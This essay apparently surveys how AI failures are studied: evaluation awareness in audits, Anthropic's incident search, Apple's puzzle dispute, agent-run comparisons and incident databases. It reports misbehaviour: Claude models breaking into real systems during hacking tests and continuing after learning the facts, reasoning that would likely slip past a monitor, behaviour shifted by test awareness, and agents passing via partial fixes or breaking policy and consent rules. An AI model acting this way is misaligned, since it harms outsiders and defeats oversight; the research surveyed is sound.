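In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should measure how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour as well as how common it is. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the audits that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse,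 or by how much. Without such an estimate, we don't know which way to correct the audit results.

### Searching for more cases

After one failure, a developer can search its records for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

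Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed the gap only while it was collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

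The relevant denominator for a failure rate is the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system and had some reason to attack it. Dividing four by 481 million would not give that rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and could hardly have contained this kind of failure. Still, Anthropic knows how many transcripts it searched, and most collections of public incident reports lack a comparable count.

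A search can also miss the failures that matter most. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its usual monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Motivated reasoning can also mislead a reviewer who relies on a model's own account of its actions.

### Lessons from ape research

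In 2025 other researchers at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticised research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. The paper compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In a famous example from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed for the water and then for the bird. *Lessons from a Chimp* argued that research on scheming, like the ape research, relies on anecdotes, lacks controls and reads intentions into behaviour.

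One reply is that a single case is enough to show that something can happen. In August, AISI took this view of the July incident. It could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, but it thought the fact that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new "alone warrants attention". Another reply is that researchers can test claims about goals, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

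The replays largely avoid relying on anecdotes, because they give rates over hundreds of runs and several models. They also include useful controls, such as replays with no clarifications, although none began before the attack. They do less to avoid reading intentions into behaviour. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and much of the evidence for it comes from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their evidence that training favours such reasoning relatively indirect. But the central finding, that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had the facts that should have stopped it, doesn't depend on any motive.

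### Does a clean record show low risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The argument is based partly on the company's experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. It therefore uses the absence of observed failures as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem.

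Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. If the tests would catch that 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. Repeating the tests won't help much if they all have the same blind spot, such as missing misalignment in a model that recognises them.

A clean result also covers only the behaviour someone tested for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants. That is little evidence about whether a model would attack an outsider to finish a hacking challenge.

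In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

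Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they say it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The incidents had already changed Anthropic's own risk estimate. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and cites the greater uncertainty the incidents caused. The METR researchers' main reason for agreeing that the risk was low will also weaken as models become more capable, even if nobody observes another failure.

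## Judging understanding from wrong and right answers

A wrong answer is often poor evidence that a model cannot do something. This matters to anyone who relies on the limits of a model's abilities, as the METR researchers did.

Cognitive scientists handle this problem by separating competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to the study of language in 1965. For example, English speakers stumble over "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it is grammatical. They know the rules but can't keep track of that many unfinished clauses. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student copies the answers.

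In 2020 the psychologist Chazz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. In their 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note that such comparisons are often uneven, because people get instructions and practice while the model gets only the question. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. When Lampinen later added a few examples to the models' prompt, to match the training people had received, the models did as well as people or better.

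Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use this case in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* to illustrate auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested. They describe three kinds.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Language models can match people on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to?", but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do unreliably without a programming tool.

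A model can do only a limited amount of processing before it answers. In one experimental model, researchers can choose how many times an internal step repeats. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, it ranked "jars" higher, but after more, it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

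Mechanistic interference happens when one process inside a model disrupts another. In the modular addition network, for example, memorised answers kept spoiling the results on new sums after the network had begun to form a general method.

### Asking a model and measuring it

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested how much the form of a question matters. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. A researcher can check directly whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method requires the model to know the grammar and also to answer a question about language.

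Hu and Levy compared asking a model questions with measuring its probabilities directly, using tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar on six models. Direct measurement generally gave results as good or better. The less a task resembled plain word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with their own probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The models are old now, and direct measurement has become harder. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped giving outsiders the necessary probabilities from one of its newer models.

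Auxiliary factors could easily be used to excuse every failure, but researchers can often remove the suspected factor and run the test again. If the model then succeeds, the factor probably caused the failure. If it still fails, there is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Both results occurred in a 2025 dispute over some puzzles.

### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate text before they answer. The team, at Apple, wanted tasks it could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

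- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may go on top of a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too.
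- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern.

The number of moves needed to solve Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disc. To move n discs, a player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

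Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to around zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general reasoning beyond a certain complexity, and that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers.

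Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* went further, calling the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "truly remote". It also admitted that many people go wrong with eight discs, which is the sort of comparison Firestone had in mind. Failing with eight discs can't prove that a model is unable to reason without proving the same about those people.

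### Replies and answers to them

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections. One was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disc solution needs about 330,000 tokens, but Apple had allowed 64,000. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

Another objection was that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With three seats in the boat, there is no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one. A model would score zero on an impossible puzzle whether or not it could reason, so those scores were no evidence of whether the models could reason.

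Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for good statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues answered these points in a revised version. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but noted that the collapse had begun at 100 to 200 moves, well within the limit. With ten discs, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so. Lawsen himself estimated that 12 or 13 discs would fit, so the hard limit cannot explain a collapse at eight. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the impossible crossings. The models they tested had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

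As for programs, they argued that the standard solution is probably in the training data, so writing it out proves little about reasoning. This seems right, but the result also fits their own finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. Both suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle and had trouble carrying out the steps. (Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, but it was a trial-and-error search, so following it would still have been a lot of work.)

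Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed two of the suspected factors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs, so output length was not the whole problem.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, the model did very well, even with 100 pairs and a boat that seats four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so nobody ever leaves their own agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few solutions exist.

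### Small errors and sudden collapses

The sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the models weren't following a method. The central hypothesis of *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, while pattern matching should collapse. But by the paper's own arithmetic, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets L steps right with probability p to the power L. Each extra disc doubles L, so even a model that follows the right method would collapse within a few discs.

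Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more detailed account. They suggest that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its text. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of a perfect answer is

a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the number of moves and r is a noise rate. The table compares this with a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The noise rate is an invented one of 1 in 10,000.

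| Discs | Moves | Perfect answers, independent errors | Perfect answers, accumulating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

The last column looks more like Apple's results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs but failed with about eight or more, even though the formula doesn't change at eight.

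Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks and three reasoning models, using about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the discs at random so that the models couldn't use a memorised solution, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy fell in the same way as in Apple's study and followed the formula. But the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They guessed that the model was switching methods between short and long sums, and when they made it use one method, the formula fitted.

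They also used the theory to improve performance. If irrelevant digits were distracting the models, labelling each digit with its place should help. Gemini 2.5 Flash with these labels multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. This is better evidence for the theory than the curves are, because each curve had two adjustable numbers, and a different assumption about how errors grow fitted about as well.

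Apple had found that the collapse remained when it removed the randomness in how a model picks each word. That rules out unlucky word choices, but not errors in the computation behind them. Another of Apple's results is harder to explain by such errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with ten. If only the number of moves mattered, the larger puzzle shouldn't have caused earlier mistakes. Perhaps the models took shortcuts when they faced a very long answer, as Lawsen suspected, but nobody seems to have tested this here.

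### Later results on the same puzzles

Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four, at graded levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, while the others often collapsed from level 2 on. GPT-5 Pro also lasted longest in Checker Jumping, despite failing at level 4 of Tower of Hanoi.

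Newer models got further, but no model was best at everything, which makes it hard to infer general reasoning ability from one puzzle. Utsho and colleagues also counted an answer as a collapse if the model didn't finish it within its token budget, so Lawsen's objection about output may apply to some of their results too.

A system built from many model calls has done far better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how it completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system assigns each call a single move and has several calls vote on the answer, so errors have little chance to build up. Its success supports the view that models fail on long lists because small errors accumulate. It doesn't show that one model could do the same alone, because the surrounding program divides up the work and keeps track of the discs.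 As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a system can have a capacity that the bare model lacks.

### Right answers without a coherent map

People can also read too much into success. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. The next turn a trained model proposed was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current location from the model's internal values in more than 90% of cases. Many people would conclude from these results that the model had learned the street plan.

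Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing routes. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, the same turns are possible afterwards. A model with a coherent map should treat the two routes alike, but these models often didn't. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions contained streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible places.

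Detours exposed the problem. When the researchers forced a model off its chosen route at about 1% of turns, the share of journeys it completed legally fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. A model could complete ordinary journeys by repeating familiar sequences of turns, so those journeys hardly tested whether it had a map. A detour put the taxi somewhere those sequences didn't cover. Models trained on random wandering coped better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they had seen more of the possible turns.

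In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues ran a similar test on planets, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law of gravitation should have done this well, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predicted forces, they got a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems.

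The model's predictions were still a success by the standard it was trained on. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that has learned the shapes of orbits can likewise predict positions without representing any force. It would be a mistake to infer from accurate predictions that the model had learned Newton's law. Like the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag, it could give right answers using a rule that didn't carry over to other cases.

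Van Duijn and colleagues describe a verbal version of this gap, called Potemkin understanding. A model may correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then, when asked to write one, fail in a way that nobody who could give the definition would. An examiner who asked only for the definition would give the model full marks.

### Failures that go out of date

Many published AI failures have not lasted long. ARC-AGI is a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. When its second version came out in March 2025, the best AI systems scored below 10%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on that version and 97.5% on the first.

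The third version, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. Opus 5 has since taken a wide lead, and six of the 25 public games now have solutions.

The scores below 1% gave little information about why the models failed, but the game records gave more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Opus 4.7 settling confidently on a wrong theory of a game and acting on it. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game it noticed a mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The two models probably needed different remedies, even though their scores were nearly the same.

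This series also shows how a record of failures can mislead. Its designers release harder versions as models master the old ones, which makes sense for measuring further progress. But models usually do badly on the newest version, so someone who looked only at that version would think AI had hardly improved. The research literature has a similar problem, since people keep reading and citing a paper about a failure long after new models have stopped failing.

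Mathematical results from autumn 2026 make it hard to maintain the broadest reading of Apple's study, that the failures at eight discs revealed a fundamental barrier to reasoning. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, an AI research system proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

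These proofs don't refute Raju and Netrapalli, though. A model working on a proof can go back and repair a faulty step, while Apple's grader rejected a list of moves at the first mistake. A model could find an important proof and still be unreliable at copying out a thousand simple moves.

A failure is more likely to stay useful if we can find its cause and use that to predict which other cases will go wrong. KataGo's trouble with rings stayed useful in this way, since retrained versions kept losing to new kinds of ring.

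The reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a good example. A language model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent much more often than it could name the celebrity when given the parent. But models reverse such facts easily when both are in the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to how training stores facts, rather than to an inability to grasp that the relation works both ways. Without the successes, the wrong answers would have fitted either explanation. Developers can also use this explanation to decide what to try, such as putting the relevant facts in the prompt, even if a newer model happens to know the celebrity in question.

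In 2023, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages written in a simple code. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. They had expected this because developers train language models to predict probable text. Reasoning models later did much better on such tasks, so the 13% is out of date as a measure of ability. But the reasoning models McCoy and colleagues tested in 2024 were still less accurate when the right answer was improbable text, and the length of their reasoning also depended on how probable the answer was.

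## Comparing failed and successful runs of AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running programs. Each attempt, or run, leaves a log of what the agent did and what happened next. Researchers who read the logs of many failed runs often sort the failures into a failure taxonomy, a list of defined failure types.

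*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. The researchers built it in stages:

1. They collected logs from seven systems, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company.
2. They read 150 logs closely and described what went wrong, letting the categories emerge from the logs instead of starting with a fixed list.
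3. They grouped the problems into 14 types under three headings. One covers the system's design, such as agents disobeying the task's specification. Another covers breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The last covers checking, when agents verify their work too little or wrongly.
4. Several people labelled the same logs independently, and the researchers measured how well they agreed.
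5. A language model then applied the labels more widely, which produced a collection of more than 1,600 labelled logs.

The labellers' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa. Like the error consistency measure for image classifiers, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score is good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labelled behaviour made the runs fail, since people could also agree perfectly about behaviour that had no effect on the outcome.

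Cemri and colleagues also used the taxonomy to improve ChatDev and another system, AG2, by clarifying the agents' instructions and changing how the agents worked together. ChatDev's success rate on one set of programming tasks rose by about 15 percentage points, though ChatDev still failed many of them. This result is better evidence about causes than the labels are, because the researchers changed something and measured the effect.

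### Why failures need a comparison

Suppose we read 100 failed runs and find that the agent skipped a check in 60 of them. To judge whether skipping the check causes failure, we also need to know how often the agent skipped it in successful runs. In the table, we assume that there are also 100 successful runs.

| Successful runs that skip the check | Likelihood ratio for failure | Failure rate when the agent skips it | Failure rate when the agent does it |
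|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1.03 | 51% | 49% |
| 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Skipping the check explains almost nothing in the first case but may explain a lot in the second. A taxonomy made only from the failures would have the same entry in both cases.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. On Lite, 72.8% of the failed runs of one agent, OpenHands, left unchanged at least one function that the project's own fix changed. The same was true of 73.4% of its successful runs, since there is often more than one place to fix a bug. Anybody reading only the failed runs would not see this, and might conclude that the agent failed because it edited the wrong part of the file.

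Editing the wrong file was a more plausible explanation for failure. OpenHands missed at least one of the right files about three times as often in failed runs (20.2%) as in successful ones (6.5%). But across the three agents and both benchmarks, 59% to 81% of failed runs changed the right files, so this doesn't explain most failures.

### Long runs and hard tasks

Majgaonkar and colleagues also found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. They suggested that developers could save money by stopping runs that go on too long. However, the failed and successful runs were not attempts at equally hard tasks.

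*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows that whether failed runs are longer than successful ones depends on how the runs are compared. It covers 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It first compares each agent's failed and successful runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%. It then compares different agents' runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. Here successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

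Both results can be true. Suppose successful runs take 22 steps on easy tasks and 66 on hard ones, while failed runs take 20 and 60. Successes are then 10% longer on both kinds of task. But if 90 of 100 successes come from easy tasks and 90 of 100 failures come from hard ones, successes average 26.4 steps and failures average 56. Failures are more than twice as long on average only because most of them come from hard tasks, which take more steps.

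The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because it compares different agents, and better agents may simply take more steps. The ideal comparison would use many runs of one agent on one task, some successful and some not, but these data contain only one run for each agent on each task. Still, length is a poor reason to stop a run, since whether longer runs appear more or less likely to succeed depends on which comparison is used.

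### Which suspected causes survived

Mehtiyev and Assunção found more consistent differences in how agents spent their steps. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that ranking the agents by wait and by tasks solved gave the same order. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer, with a correlation of −0.78. Agents that spent more of the run on checking also tended to solve more tasks, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.50. One agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending almost no steps on checks.

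These are correlations across 19 agents, and each agent behaved similarly on simple and complex tasks. So the results mostly show that better agents have different habits, but those habits may not be why they are better. The underlying language model is an obvious alternative explanation. Pairs of agents with the same recent Claude model had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, even when their frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) differed. Pairs with the same framework but different models had the same outcome on 47% to 88%. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for varying the model and the framework together, which makes it impossible to tell which one caused a difference in behaviour.

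The best way to find out whether a habit matters is to change it. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with writing new test files, which programmers generally consider good practice. They began with existing runs from six models. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner had written no test file in 17.5% of its failed runs and 7.7% of its successful ones, so skipping tests remained a possible cause of failure. But models that wrote test files more often did not necessarily solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

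The researchers then reran four models, including DeepSeek, on all 500 tasks with instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing them as asked on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13, and no change was statistically significant. The factor of 2.3 therefore probably came mostly from something else, such as task difficulty. A small effect is still possible, particularly for models that often ignored the instruction. The agents could also still run a project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't refute the broader link between checking and success.

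Studies of other agents have found similar possible causes of failure. *Gym-Anything* (2026) compared 701 successful and 2,280 failed runs by agents that operate ordinary software. Problems with access, such as failed logins, took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones. A failed login could plausibly stop an agent from finishing. Agents also switched from the normal interface to other tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, but an agent might switch because the run is already going badly. In that case the switch would be a symptom, and forbidding it could make things worse.

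Comparing failed and successful runs can also rule out a suspected sign of failure. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) looked for recurring patterns in both kinds of run. In one web-browsing dataset, it found that clicking on visible parts of a page did not in itself indicate failure and was, if anything, associated with success. In successful runs, coding agents tended to run code that confirmed the problem before changing anything, while in failed runs they often relied on unchecked assumptions. This fits the finding about early edits, but both findings are correlations.

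### Runs that pass by a faulty route

All of these comparisons classify runs by their final result. Some runs reach the right result using a method that would fail a stricter standard, and a sample of failed runs does not include them.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked for "Lucky Passes" among 1,136 runs that had passed the tests on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known ways to solve it. They then scored the other runs by how well they matched the map and how sensibly they moved from exploring to editing to checking. They classed 122 runs, or 10.7%, as lucky. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

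The lucky runs were very different from one another. In 42 of them, the agent succeeded through repeated trial and error. In 41, it made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests had gaps. Another 19 were short runs with no checking, and in five the agent wandered for a long time. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid approach, which isn't a fault. The partial fixes are the clearest hidden failures, and they make up 3.6% of all passes.

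Hidden failures seem to be much more common when a task comes with rules about how to do it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models acting as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The benchmark, τ-bench, counted a run as successful if it reached the right outcome, but between 27% and 78% of these successes involved a violation such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. The models completed 18% to 58% of tasks on all four attempts, but none completed more than 24% once runs with violations were excluded. These results call for caution because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, though a manual check upheld 30 of 32 violations in GPT-5's airline runs.

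Figures like these depend heavily on which rules are counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on a later version of the benchmark. Many violations were minor. The most common was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same step. Another was adding $248 and $259 without the required calculator, although the answer, $507, was right.

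The violations in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, are harder to dismiss. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Across all runs, 82% of the incidents involving permissions concerned the patient's consent. Among runs that achieved every outcome, the share that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest setting to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%), but broke a rule in 36% of them. Anyone who collected only runs with a bad outcome would miss all 254 runs that broke a rule but achieved every outcome.

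Hidden failures also make a real cause of failure look weaker when failed runs are compared with successful ones. In the earlier example, 60% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones skipped a check, a ratio of 6. If 15% of the apparent successes were really failures, and 60% of those skipped the check, then 17.5% of all apparent successes would have skipped it, and the ratio would fall to 3.4.

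### The case for failure taxonomies

Taxonomies are still useful. Reading failed runs is a good way to find behaviors to count when comparing them with successful runs. An engineer who sees an agent ignore a correct warning from another agent can also start investigating the problem without knowing how often that happens in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a text terminal, treats taxonomies and comparisons as complementary and adds a taxonomy that links why runs fail to how they fail.

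A shared vocabulary also lets researchers compare results. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses the labels from Cemri and colleagues to describe errors in a different group of multi-agent systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matches its own types of failure to theirs and identifies several with no counterpart, such as an agent never discovering that another could do something useful. Conversely, three of Cemri and colleagues' types, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. The common labels made it easy to see that a taxonomy partly reflects which systems its makers sampled.

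Some tasks have no successful runs to compare. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though each task needed at most ten changes in a single file. They compared these with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. Five of the 90 features they measured differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as we would expect by chance, although three of those differences were considerably stronger than the 5% level requires.

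In the failed runs, the best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten they misjudged where or how broadly to make the change. One task was to fix a bug in matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On some Mac screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. The bug caused it to save the doubled value, so the setting doubled again each time someone reloaded the figure. The official fix restores the original value before saving. The agent instead tried to stop the doubling by editing four files that handle the display.

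Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents are bad at judging which part of a program should change. This is a plausible hypothesis, and engineers could test it by giving agents information about how a program's parts depend on each other. But they should first check whether these 12 tasks are faulty. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model kept failing and found faults in most of them, and some of these tasks may have similar faults.

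## AI incident databases and the cases they miss

Researchers who test an agent on a benchmark have logs of both its successes and its failures. Once an AI system is in ordinary use, the public record consists mostly of failures, many of them collected in incident databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". A failure here is any event that meets a database's definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that these definitions differ.

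| Database | What counts as an incident | Where reports come from | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | A news platform groups articles, and language models classify them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
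| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Public reports, including submissions from anyone | Over 2,000 incidents |

A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in the OECD monitor, which defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The databases also overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

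The AIID depends on a fairly small group of people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit articles they have read about incidents, so the collection partly reflects what they happen to read.

### From event to entry

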